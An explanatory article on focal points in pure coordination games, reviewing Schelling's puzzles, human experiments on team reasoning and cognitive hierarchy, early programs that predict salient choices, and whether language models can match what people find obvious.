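# Can language models predict which answers people find obvious?

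## What is a focal point?

A focal point is an answer that people converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. It is also called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* was first published in 1960. In the book's best-known example, you have to meet somebody in New York City, but you haven't been told where, have no prior understanding with the other person about a place, and can't communicate. The other person has the same instructions, and you must both try to guess the same place. A follow-up question gives the date of the meeting and asks for the time, to the minute.

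A majority of Schelling's respondents chose to meet at the information booth at Grand Central Station, and virtually all chose noon. If people guessed at random, hardly any of them would meet.

Schelling described the sample as unscientific, and the answer depended a good deal on who was in it. Many of the respondents were students at Yale, in New Haven, Connecticut. Schelling explained the answer in *Thomas Schelling*, an interview by Steelman (2005). In the 1950s, most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students attended women's colleges, so couples often met in New York, and their trains all ran to Grand Central. Schelling added that by 2005 students "almost never give that response".

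The idea came from a road trip. Schelling and two college friends lost each other for a while in San Antonio, when one of them went to buy food and a police officer made the driver move the car. Afterwards, each spent an afternoon working out alone where they should meet if it happened again in another city. They wanted a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could direct them to, and that public transport would reach. These general criteria left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. All three chose the post office because on the trip they had shared the habit of collecting their letters from home at post offices.

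Schelling tried several other puzzles on small groups. In each, the respondents wanted to give the same answer as a partner or as everyone else.

| Puzzle | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Check one square in a grid of sixteen | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | About two-fifths |
| Name a sum of money, which you receive if all name the same | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
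| Divide $100 into two piles, as your partner will | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Vote for the winner of a second ballot, given the first-round votes | The leader, who was one vote ahead | 20 of 22 |
| Find a fellow parachutist, using identical maps | The bridge | 7 of 8 |

The groups were small, and Schelling presented the puzzles as typical of ones that a good share of people can solve, so the table doesn't show how often people coordinate in general. Controlled experiments on people came later, but these informal ones do show that people can beat chance by a wide margin on questions where no answer is better than any other.

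Schelling thought that most focal points are prominent in some way, and that uniqueness matters about as much as prominence. One map in the experiments had a single house and many crossroads. Eleven people went to the house and all met, while the four who preferred crossroads each went to a different one. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. A house may be more prominent than a crossroads, but if there are three similar houses, two people who both decide on "a house" have only a one-in-three chance of meeting.

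Prominence also depends on who is choosing. Ordinary people trying to find each other in a circular area may well head for the centre, but only people who know some mathematics would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular area.

### Why the payoffs cannot settle the matter

The New York question is a pure coordination game, in which players win only if they choose the same option, and the payoff is the same whichever option that is. Here is a version with three places. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other person's.

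| | Other: Grand Central | Other: Times Square | Other: Central Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You: Grand Central** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **You: Times Square** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You: Central Park** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The standard tool for analysing such a table is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose both people go to Grand Central. If either person alone switched to Times Square, their payoff would drop from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch, and Grand Central is an equilibrium. The same argument applies to Times Square and Central Park. The game therefore has three equilibria in which both players choose a definite place, and all three give the same payoffs.

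Swapping the names "Grand Central" and "Central Park" throughout the table leaves every payoff unchanged. A player who looked only at payoffs would therefore have no reason to prefer one place to another, and could do no better than pick at random. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a player who picks each of n options with equal probability will match the other player with probability 1/n, whatever the other player does, and that no other way of choosing can guarantee more. This is because the other player might also be picking evenly at random, in which case every option has the same 1/n chance of matching.

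Players who choose at random from a long list rarely pick the same item. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who must name the same number between 1 and 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers win, so random players succeed one time in a hundred. But people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

Players coordinate by using labels, which are the words, numbers, pictures or positions that distinguish one option from another. Classical game theory usually assumes that labels don't affect what players choose, and for many games this assumption is harmless. In a pure coordination game, however, labels are the only useful information. Ballestero and colleagues illustrate this with heads or tails. If labels had no influence, a game that rewards two players for naming the same side of a coin would be equivalent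 to one that rewards them for naming different sides, and players would succeed half the time in both. In practice, people do well at naming the same side because both can say heads, but naming different sides is much harder because they would first need a way to settle who says which.

Aharon and colleagues formally define the focal point as the equilibrium with the highest salience score, a number for how strongly an equilibrium stands out to a player. Two people using this definition will choose the same equilibrium only if they rank the options alike and break ties alike. The scores vary with the setting and nobody knows them in advance, so the only way to find out what stands out to a group is to ask its members to choose and then count the answers.

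### Measuring agreement

The usual way to count is the agreement rate: the chance that two members of one group, drawn at random, give the same answer. Many papers call it the coordination index. If N people answer a question, and m of them choose a particular option, then

c = Σ m(m − 1) / N(N − 1)

where the sum runs over all the options. The chance that the first person drawn chose a given option is m/N. One person has now left the pool, so the chance that the second person chose it as well is (m − 1)/(N − 1). Multiply the two, add up the results for every option, and you have c. It is 1 when everybody agrees and 0 when no two people do.

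In Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Two respondents drawn at random would therefore have won the prize with probability c = (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1290/1722, or about 0.75.

With only two options, people choosing at random would have won half the time. To allow for this, researchers multiply the agreement rate by the number of options, which gives the normalised agreement rate (called the normalised coordination index, or NCI, in many papers). Random choice then scores 1 on average, however many options there are. Heads or tails scores about 1.5.

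The grid of sixteen squares shows why the adjustment is useful. The 24 people who checked the upper left corner contribute 24 × 23 / (41 × 40), or about 0.34, to the agreement rate. Even if no two people had chosen the same square anywhere else, the normalised rate would be about 5.4. These respondents matched each other less often than those given the coin question, but their agreement rate was a much larger multiple of chance.

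The normalised rate has two limitations. Its maximum is the number of options, which is 2 for the coin and 16 for the grid, so an average across questions is influenced more by those with more options. It also can't be calculated when the number of options is unknown, as when people are asked to name a place in New York. For open questions like that, researchers normally report the plain agreement rate.

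Many pairs can fail to meet even when a focal point is the obvious answer. If just over half of people go to Grand Central, two people chosen at random will both be there only about one time in four.

### Putting the question to a language model

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the opening "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The text that a user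 supplies is called the prompt.

Because the system draws its tokens at random, the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how much they vary. The system divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and a high one narrows them. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 100, all four words in the example have a probability of about 0.25.

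Many recent models also reason in writing, working through a problem before they answer. Developers encourage this by training models on problems that have several steps and a clear right answer, such as those in mathematics. Some models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning they write.

Ballestero and colleagues gave language models puzzles like Schelling's. In one, they told a model to choose any city in the world, explained that another language model was choosing at the same time, and promised a reward only if both chose the same city. They asked each model each question 50 times, with no memory of its earlier answers. One model's 50 answers can therefore be used in the formula for c in place of answers from 50 people.

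However, copies of a model can agree often for a trivial reason. At a temperature close to zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so two copies with the same prompt will match whether or not anything in the model corresponds to considering what the other player would say. They can match even on an answer that no person would give.

So whether models agree with one another is one question, and whether they choose what people choose is another. Imagine a model that answers "tails" every time. Its agreement rate with itself is 1, better than the 0.75 of Schelling's respondents. Paired with one of those respondents at random, it would win one time in seven. (That last figure is a match rate, the chance that a model's answer is the same as that of a randomly drawn person.)

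Aharon and colleagues point out that systems built on different models may fail to coordinate with one another if different things stand out to them, even when each system is competent on its own. Even when models agree closely with one another, what stands out to them may not stand out to a person working with one. If the person and the model can exchange only a few messages, they may have no chance to discover the difference.

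## How do people find the same answer without talking?

Schelling's puzzles showed that people often match, but not whether wanting to match made any difference. Perhaps most people would say heads even without a prize for matching, because heads comes to mind first. To check, you need a second group who answer the same questions with no reason to match.

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) reports this comparison for requests such as "Name any flower". Pickers could give any answer. Coordinators could too, but each was trying to match the answer of a partner in the room whose identity they would never learn. *Common salience* (Geurts, 2015) lists the leading answers to four of the questions, in percentages that fit groups of 88 pickers and 90 coordinators. The agreement rates below are approximate because they are calculated from those leading answers, with a small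 allowance for the rest.

| Question | Leading answers when picking | Leading answers when matching | Agreement rate, picking | Agreement rate, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose 35%, daffodil 14% | Rose 67%, daisy 13% | about 0.17 | about 0.47 |
| Any year | 1971 8%, 1990 and 2000 7% each | 1990 61%, 2000 11% | under 0.05 | about 0.39 |
| Any colour | Blue 39%, red 33% | Red 59%, blue 28% | about 0.27 | about 0.43 |
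| Any positive number | 7 11%, 2 10% | 1 40%, 7 14% | under 0.05 | about 0.21 |

Agreement increased on all four questions, though not always in the same way. Among flowers, rose was already the most common answer and became more common. The answers for years changed much more. Pickers chose many different years, with 1971 slightly ahead, and a student taking part in about 1990 could well have been born in 1971. Coordinators mostly wrote 1990, which was probably the current year and so meant the same thing to everyone in the room. The most common colour changed from blue among pickers to red among coordinators.

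The number choices are the hardest to explain by personal taste. Fewer than 5% of people who simply picked a number wrote 1, but 40% of those trying to match someone else did. Economists use the term primary salience for how often people choose an option when they have no reason to match anyone. If primary salience had determined the matching group's answers, 7 would have been the most common and 1 would have been rare.

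*Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2017) gives exact agreement rates for more categories. The researchers asked 100 people at the University of East Anglia, in England, to give the same answer as a partner in 16 categories. Each person answered open questions in eight categories and, in the other eight, chose from a list of the five most common open answers in a pilot study.

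| Category | Open question: top answer | Agreement rate | List of five: top answer | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Football | 0.85 | Football | 0.65 |
| Flowers | Rose | 0.53 | Rose | 0.35 |
| Cities | London | 0.42 | Norwich | 0.46 |
| Car makers | Ford | 0.42 | Ferrari | 0.33 |
| Positive numbers | 1 | 0.18 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Metals | Iron | 0.24 | Gold | 0.57 |

The open-question rates for flowers and numbers are close to those of the 1994 coordinators, so these answers seem fairly stable. Surprisingly, a list of five options produced clearly more agreement than the open question in only one of the 16 categories, metals. The open question produced more agreement in six, though four of those differences passed only a lenient statistical test, and the other nine categories showed no clear difference. The most common number also changed from 1 on the open question to 10 on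 the list, even though the list included 1. So people trying to match aren't just looking up a fixed favourite for each category.

### Guessing what other people would pick

Geurts sets out Margaret Gilbert's 1989 objection to the idea that everybody says rose simply because everybody knows it stands out. Suppose that rose stands out to both of us and that we both know this. I still have no reason to say rose unless I expect you to say it, and the same is true for you. Each of us needs to know what the other will say before choosing, so the reasoning can't start.

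Cognitive hierarchy theory gets it started by assuming that some people don't reason about the other player at all. The theory sorts players into levels:

- A level 0 player just picks, without thinking about anyone else.
- A level 1 player believes that the others are at level 0, and chooses whatever would match them most often.
- A level 2 player believes that the others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and chooses whatever would match that mixture most often.

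Higher levels continue in the same way. (A close relative, the level-k model, has each player believe that all the others are exactly one level down. For the games here it makes no difference.)

In a pure coordination game, the levels quickly settle on the same answer. If level 1 players expect 35% of pickers to say rose and fewer to name any other flower, they all say rose. A level 2 player expects an even larger share to say rose, and so says rose too. A modest lead among pickers therefore becomes a large lead among people who are trying to match, as happened with flowers.

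This works even if nobody is actually at level 0, because a level 1 player needs only a belief about pickers, and that belief may be wrong. An option's secondary salience is how often people believe it is the one that others would most often just pick. If the coordinators in the number question wrongly believed that pickers favour 1, cognitive hierarchy theory could explain their answers after all. Comparing pickers with coordinators can't rule this out, so later experimenters added a task in which people guess what others would pick.

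### Looking for a rule that would work for everyone

In team reasoning, a player who identifies with a group can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" *Testing team reasoning* describes the second question as the one an ordinary individual player asks, and its answer depends on what the other player will do. The paper also reports that identifying with a group is related to how people coordinate in pure coordination games.

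A team reasoner in a matching game goes through roughly these steps:

1. Think of rules that would pick an answer, such as "say your favourite" or "say the smallest".
2. For each rule, work out how often two people would match if both of them followed it.
3. Find the rule with the highest rate.
4. Follow it, without first trying to predict the other player.

The last step gets rid of Gilbert's regress, but many economists dislike it. Standard economics explains what groups do by what individuals choose for themselves, given their beliefs about one another. A team reasoner instead does their part in the best joint plan without relying on any such beliefs.

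An option has Schelling salience if it stands out under a rule that would lead players to the same answer if they all followed it. The number 1 has a lot of Schelling salience because "say the smallest positive number" leaves only one answer, whereas people following "say your favourite number" would give many different ones. There is no largest number, and as Hargreaves Heap and colleagues point out, there are too many even numbers for evenness to single one out. In a short list, both the lowest and the highest number stand out, which may be why Hargreaves Heap and colleagues saw choices shift from 1 to 10.

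Geurts observes that an option chosen this way need not have stood out to either player beforehand. They may notice it only because they need something to agree on, which would explain why so few pickers chose 1.

Step 1 of the account has a weakness, because any option is the unique winner under some rule if you allow rules as odd as "say the flower whose name comes fourth in the dictionary". Two players have to think of the same rule, or at least of rules that pick the same option. Geurts suggests that they look for a feature that both have most probably noticed, and that both know the other has noticed. That is sensible, but it means you can't predict a team reasoner's answer from logic alone, without knowing what people notice.

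### A list on which the accounts disagree

With roses, both theories predict the same answer. To tell them apart, you need a list in which an obvious rule singles out an option that few people would otherwise pick. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) used such lists, for example Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Mannheim, a smaller German city, is the only one that isn't a capital.

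Suppose 30% of pickers choose Berlin, 25% Madrid, 20% Brussels, 15% Lisbon and 10% Mannheim. A level 1 player who knows this would win 30% of the time with Berlin but only 10% with Mannheim, and so chooses Berlin. Level 2 players expect a mix of pickers and level 1 players, so they choose Berlin too, and no one above level 0 chooses Mannheim.

A team reasoner compares rules:

| Rule | Options that fit | Chance that two followers match |
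|---|---|---|
| Choose whatever you like | All five | 0.3² + 0.25² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.1² = 0.225 |
| Choose a capital | Four | 1/4 |
| Choose the one that isn't a capital | Mannheim | 1 |

The team reasoner chooses Mannheim because it is the odd one out. The rule "choose the largest capital" would also leave one option, but only for people who know whether Berlin is larger than Madrid and trust their partner to know it too.

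Bardsley and colleagues used their lists in three tasks. In the pick task, people choose any option, which measures primary salience. In the guess task, they guess what another player picked, which measures secondary salience. In the coordinate task, they try to choose the same option as another player. If people coordinate by climbing the cognitive hierarchy, the most common answer in the guess task should also be the most common in the coordinate task. A shift to an option that people neither pick nor expect others to pick is evidence for team reasoning.

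The same researchers ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham, and got different results. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, show the contrast with one list of cities from each. In Amsterdam, Mannheim was the odd one out. It got 17% of the guesses about what others would pick, but 44% of the choices when players were trying to coordinate. The Nottingham list was Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, where only Calais isn't a capital. Paris got 51% of the guesses and 61% of the choices when players were trying to coordinate. So the Amsterdam players moved to the odd one out, as team reasoners would, while the Nottingham players stayed with the city they expected others to pick.

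The Amsterdam result is more informative than the Nottingham result, because cognitive hierarchy theory can't easily explain a jump from 17% to 44%. The Nottingham result fits cognitive hierarchy theory well but doesn't rule out team reasoning, since a team that settled on the rule "choose the most famous city" would also have chosen Paris. The English players evidently didn't use the odd-one-out rule.

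Bardsley and colleagues thought the experiments differed because players recognise which kind of reasoning a situation calls for, and most people in each place recognised the same kind. This may be right, but the lists and the countries changed together, so the comparison can't identify the cause. It may have mattered only that one list contained Paris, since players have little need for a cleverer rule when half of all guesses already agree on a city.

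The cleverer rule didn't produce more matches in practice. If the Amsterdam players who avoided Mannheim split evenly over the four capitals, two players drawn at random would have matched about 27% of the time, compared with about 41% in Nottingham under the same assumption. A rule that would work perfectly if everyone followed it can do worse than a mediocre rule that more people follow.

### When famous names get in the way

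Gneezy and Rottenstreich have a lower opinion than Bardsley and colleagues of people's skill at coordinating without talking. They gave students at the University of California, San Diego, lists of two American presidents and one Chinese city, and varied how famous the names were. They used the pick, guess and coordinate tasks, and added another in which people earned money for identifying the odd one out. In the coordinate task, people won $5 if their answers matched. All participants shuffled cards showing the options, so nobody could rely on a rule like "choose the first one".

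This table shows how many people chose the Chinese city in each task.

| List | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Find the different one | Normalised agreement rate, coordinate task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% | 1.41 |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 71% | 76% | 74% | 94% | 1.75 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% | 0.98 |
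| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% | 1.03 |

Coordinators did fairly well by choosing the city when the list included two obscure presidents, but only about as well as people choosing at random when it included Lincoln and Washington. Yet when Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked people directly which option was different, 80% or more found it, even in the lists where hardly any coordinators made good use of it. People can know which option is the odd one out without thinking to use it to coordinate.

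Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that people use team reasoning when no option is famous and fall back on secondary salience when some are. The evidence that famous options disrupt coordination is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, 49% of people guessing what the pickers would choose said Lincoln. Coordinators who shared that view and relied on secondary salience should have chosen Lincoln, but 37% of coordinators chose Lincoln and 40% chose Washington. Most clearly weren't following the odd-one-out rule, which would have led them to Tianjin, but they didn't agree on whom the pickers would favour either.

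When the presidents were obscure, Tianjin was already the most common pick, so cognitive hierarchy theory also predicts Tianjin. The case for team reasoning there depends on the rise in Tianjin's share from 46% of guesses to 64% of coordinators' answers. Some of this rise could come from level 2 players, who expect level 1 players to choose Tianjin.

These results also don't explain the difference between Amsterdam and Nottingham. Both lists put one lesser-known place among famous capitals, but only the English players chose by fame. Gneezy and Rottenstreich suspect that even more Dutch players would have chosen Mannheim from a list of obscure English towns.

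### What if people expect random choices?

In another version of cognitive hierarchy theory, level 0 players are equally likely to choose any option. This version can explain focal points surprisingly well if people group the options when they describe them to themselves.

In another of Bardsley and colleagues' lists, the options were Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, and the most common choice was Ford. Suppose that players see only two options, "the ordinary brand" and "a luxury brand". A level 1 player expects their partner to pick between these at random. The player chooses Ford because it wins half the time, while a given luxury brand wins only a sixth of the time, since a partner who also picks luxury could choose any of three brands. A team reasoner also chooses Ford, because two people who follow the rule "the ordinary brand" always match, while two who follow "a luxury brand" match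 a third of the time. The accounts involve quite different reasoning, but both predict Ford, so you can't tell them apart from the answers.

*Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) examines a game that the economist Herbert Gintis proposed in 2003. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount. If they differ, each player loses the larger of the two.

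Team reasoning is easy to apply. The best thing for both players is that both choose 10, so each chooses 10. Now consider someone who expects the partner to choose at random. If this person chooses x, then

- the partner matches with probability 1/10, and the player wins x;
- the partner goes lower with probability (x − 1)/10, and the player loses x;
- the partner chooses some higher number y, each with probability 1/10, and the player loses y.

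Adding these up gives an expected payoff of (2.5x − 0.5x² − 55)/10.

| Choice | Expected payoff against a random partner |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.3 |
| 2 | −5.2 |
| 3 | −5.2 |
| 4 | −5.3 |
| 10 | −8.0 |

Every choice loses money on average, but 2 and 3 lose the least and 10 loses the most. A player who expects others to choose randomly should therefore choose 2 or 3, while a team reasoner should choose 10.

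Bardsley and Ule had pairs of people play the game in two conditions. In one, both players chose freely. In the other, a computer chose at random for one player, and their partner knew this. A second experiment used harder games with the same structure, meant to make players doubt whether their partners would work out the answer. Such doubt should favour cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players expect others to reason less well than they do.

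Team reasoning accounted for the most common behaviour, although Bardsley and Ule also found variation between players that they couldn't explain. The results didn't fit the idea that people respond to expected randomness, but a few people did behave as if they expected random choices in the harder games.

This is good evidence against the random version of the theory. It barely weakens the version with salient picks, because 10 is both the top of the scale and the biggest prize, so a player might well expect unreflective people to choose it. Bardsley and Ule accept that salience explains some coordination, and meant their test for the coordination it doesn't explain. The game also has unequal prizes, and payoffs can affect how people reason. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, found that people are more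 likely to reason as a team when the option that is best for the team also gives the players more equal payoffs.

### Measuring what stands out

The salience version of cognitive hierarchy theory depends on what level 0 players do, which its users have sometimes simply assumed. Wolff's *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model* checks an influential case. Four boxes in a row are labelled A, B, A and A. One player hides a treasure in a box, and the other may open one box to find it. In theory, both players should choose each box a quarter of the time. In experiments, both choose the third box, the A in the middle, much more often than that, and seekers do so even more than hiders.

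Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri explained this in 2007 with a level-k model. They assumed that the B stands out because of its label and the end boxes because of their position, which leaves the third box as the least salient. A level 1 hider expects a naive seeker to overlook the third box, and puts the treasure there. A level 2 seeker foresees this and opens the third box. The whole explanation depends on the assumption that people overlook that box.

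Wolff measured the salience of the boxes in six ways, with different people each time. The measures included the pick and guess tasks, a contest to name the consensus ranking, and ratings of how conspicuous each box was. Only some participants knew about the hiding game.

| Measure | First A | B | Middle A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked it (405 people) | 21% | 38% | 35% | 6% |
| Average guess of how many picked it (72 people) | 21% | 41% | 22% | 15% |
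| Average rating from 0 to 10 (90 people) | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Average rating after hearing about the game (90 people) | 3.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

B ranked highest on every measure, but the middle A was never clearly the lowest. Over a third of pickers chose the middle A, and hardly any chose the last box. Given these picks, the model predicts that the level 1 hider will use the last box and the level 2 seeker will look there, which isn't what people do. None of the six measures made the standard model fit. Wolff could make it fit by assuming that players choose the salient option whenever their expected payoffs are equal. But this modified model failed in a discoordination game, where both players win by choosing different boxes, even when Wolff used each participant's own judgement of what was salient.

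Crawford replies that level-k models were never meant for coordination games, and that team reasoning is the right theory for those. Hide-and-seek is a different kind of game, since one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. So Wolff's results don't refute a cognitive hierarchy account of how people coordinate, but they do show that in any game it is risky to assume what stands out to people without testing it. The table also shows that people guessed 22% would pick the middle A, when 35% did. Predicting coordinators' choices from what pickers do will go wrong wherever coordinators are mistaken about pickers.

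A larger comparison shows that people choose differently when they are trying to coordinate than they do in other games. Wolff's *The Lottery Player's Fallacy* combines data from over 2,000 participants who chose from rows of four labelled options in various games. A separate group of 140 people bet on one option in each row, and a die decided which option won. The most common bet was also the most common choice of hiders and of seekers in 94% of cases. It matched the most common choice of people trying to coordinate in only 31%, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Hiders and seekers seem to give up on strategy and choose as if they were placing a bet, while people who want to match use some other basis for their choice.

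### What a predictor would have to know

A formula or language model for predicting these choices could start with what people like or mention most. This is nearly enough for some questions, such as those about flowers, but it fails badly for numbers. Predicting number choices also requires information about which features of a set people notice and which simple rules they draw from those features. For people who choose by reasoning about what others will pick, the prediction must also account for their beliefs about others' choices, including mistaken ones.

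It also has to know how many people reason in each way. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues tried to supply this in a second experiment. They took seven rules, among them "choose your favourite", "choose the best known" and "choose the least similar", and asked people to apply each of them to the same categories as before. They then estimated how often the coordinators in the first experiment had been using each rule. In symbols, if a share w(r) of people follow rule r, and a follower of r gives answer x with probability p(x | r), the share of people who give answer x is

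P(x) = Σ w(r) p(x | r)

where the sum runs over the rules. The agreement rates that they predicted this way were close to the real ones, though somewhat too low.

The shares w(r) mattered a great deal. If everyone had followed the same rule, they would have agreed more on the lists than on the open questions, whichever of the seven rules it was. The real coordinators tended to agree more on the open questions, partly because they used different rules for the two formats. A predictor can therefore model every rule correctly and still be wrong about which one people use. Always predicting the odd one out would have matched 44% of the coordinators on the Amsterdam list. In Nottingham, the same strategy would have predicted Calais, but 61% of the people there said Paris.

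## Could earlier programs predict what people would choose?

Long before language models, computer scientists wrote programs to find focal points. They had to turn ideas like "the odd one out" into something a program could calculate.

### Four properties that make an option stand out

In *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (2000), Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster looked for criteria that would work on any kind of problem. They used four properties that Kraus and Rosenschein had defined in a workshop paper (in Steiner and Müller's *Pre-Proceedings of the 3rd European Workshop on Modeling Autonomous Agents*, 1991). In one of the workshop paper's examples, robots on Mars lose radio contact and have to meet again on unfamiliar ground. In another, a robot cleaning an auditorium finds a lost article and has to leave it where the owner will look.

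An option can stand out through

- **uniqueness**, if it is the only one with some feature;
- **uniqueness complement**, if it is the only one without some feature;
- **centrality**, if the other options lie symmetrically around it, so that for every other option y there is an option z with y − x = x − z, where x is the central option;
- **extremeness**, if it comes first or last in some order, such as height or size.

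Mannheim, the only city on the Amsterdam list that isn't a capital, has the second property. As an example of all four properties, suppose two people have agreed to meet at a bus stop on a straight road but haven't said which stop.

| Stop | Distance along the road | Café | Shelter | Why it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 km | No | Yes | Extremeness: nearest the start |
| B | 1 km | Yes | Yes | Uniqueness: the only one with a café |
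| C | 2 km | No | Yes | Centrality: two stops on either side, equally spaced |
| D | 3 km | No | No | Uniqueness complement: the only one without a shelter |
| E | 4 km | No | Yes | Extremeness: farthest from the start |

Every stop stands out in some way, so the properties alone don't determine which one to choose. Kraus and Rosenschein saw this difficulty. If you have to divide $100 into two piles, you could make a case for 16 and 84, because 1916 and 1984 were the only pair of twentieth-century years whose last two digits add up to 100 in which Americans elected presidents with equally long surnames, Wilson and Reagan. But you could hardly expect a partner to think of that.

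Kraus and Rosenschein's program favours whatever is easiest to find. It first checks single features, such as being red, then pairs, such as being a red house, then groups of three. It stops at a set depth and keeps the candidates that appeared earliest and still qualify. When the task is to name a positive number, the program considers a growing range of numbers. The largest number changes at every step, but 1 is always the smallest, so the program chooses 1, as many of Schelling's respondents did.

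This doesn't help with the bus stops, because each stands out through a single feature and so appears at the first step. A designer could add a rule that uniqueness beats extremeness, but would have to decide on that rule in advance. Schelling's election puzzle is harder still. Robinson had the most votes, 29, and White the fewest, 9, so both are extreme. People chose Robinson, because having the most votes matters more than having the fewest when picking a winner. Kraus and Rosenschein left the problem of how a program could tell which comparison is relevant to future work.

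Even an unresolved set of candidates is useful. If four places out of twenty stand out, two robots that choose among those four at random will meet a quarter of the time instead of a twentieth. In simulations on randomly generated problems, Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster found that focal points could be an effective way for programs to coordinate with each other. (Language models seem to gain little from the same four properties: Aharon and colleagues listed them in a prompt, and it had little effect on coordination.)

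### Learning how much each property matters

The programs in those simulations ran the same algorithm, so they agreed, as expected. In *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*, Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010) tried to match people's choices instead. They slightly changed the list of properties, using "singularity" for anything that makes an option rare or distinctive and adding "firstness", which favours the first option in a list or the one closest to the player.

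They found evidence for firstness in Schelling's coin puzzle. When they asked "Heads or Tails?", 23 of 30 people said heads, but only 13 of 29 other people did when the question was "Tails or Heads?"

The simplest version of their method gives each option points for its properties and chooses the option with the highest total. They illustrate it with the list 15, 18, 100, 8, 13.

| Number | What earns it points | Score |
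|---|---|---|
| 15 | First in the list; one of only two odd numbers | 2 |
| 18 | Nothing | 0 |
| 100 | Middle of the list; largest; unusual number of digits | 3 |
| 8 | Smallest; unusual number of digits | 2 |
| 13 | One of only two odd numbers; the only prime | 2 |

The prediction is 100, but it depends on how the designer interprets the properties. "Central" here means the middle of the list, though it could equally well mean the middle value, 15. Then 15 would score 3 and 100 would score 2, so the prediction would change.

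Zuckerman and colleagues therefore trained a program on people's choices to learn how much weight to give each property. They collected answers to three tasks in which people tried to choose what others would choose.

| Task | Who supplied the answers | Success of random choice | Gain from using the properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of three identical piles of money on a coloured 5-by-5 board | Over 275 website visitors, with about 3,000 boards between them | 33% | 28 points |
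| Choose one of five election candidates, who differ in sex, age, height and profession | 82 students | 20% | 22 points |
| Choose one of seven shapes in a row, each a circle, rectangle or triangle | 78 students | 14% | 18 points |

The last column compares two ways of describing the same questions to the program. One was a raw description, such as the colour and contents of every square on the board. The other gave only each option's scores on the four properties. With each, the researchers trained standard classifiers on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Classifiers are programs that learn from examples to sort cases into categories. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the choice of the person who had played that game, or of the majority if several people had.

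The classifiers did only 5 to 10 percentage points better than chance when given raw descriptions. When given the properties, they correctly predicted people's choices about two-thirds of the time on the piles of money. They did best where one pile scored far above the others, and matched people on 78% of the boards with the largest gap. A small gap therefore gives some warning that a question will be hard to predict.

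The properties also helped predict choices on unfamiliar boards. The researchers replaced the colours with black-and-white textures, added a fourth texture, and changed the board to 6 by 4. They then tested the classifiers, without retraining them, on answers from 85 more students. The classifier trained on raw descriptions fell to chance, but the one trained on the properties was still right about 62% of the time, compared with about 45% for the version that just adds up points.

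However, the researchers had to define the properties by hand for each task. On the money boards, a pile was central if it lay exactly between two others, and singular if few squares shared its colour. Its firstness depended on how many moves away it was, and extremeness was not used. Zuckerman and colleagues had no automatic way to choose the best set of rules, and they acknowledge that collecting enough human answers could be too expensive for some uses. They also considered only games in which every match pays the same, unlike the partly competitive Bargaining Table that Aharon and colleagues gave to language models.

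The method did less well when people could meet on any of eight squares, each with a picture of a tree, grass, stones or a lake. The classifier was right about 34% of the time with the properties and 16% with raw descriptions, compared with 12.5% for random choice. The 34% is hard to judge because the match rate of a program that gives one answer per board can't exceed the share of people who chose the most common answer, and that share may have been low.

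### Predicting choices from where people look

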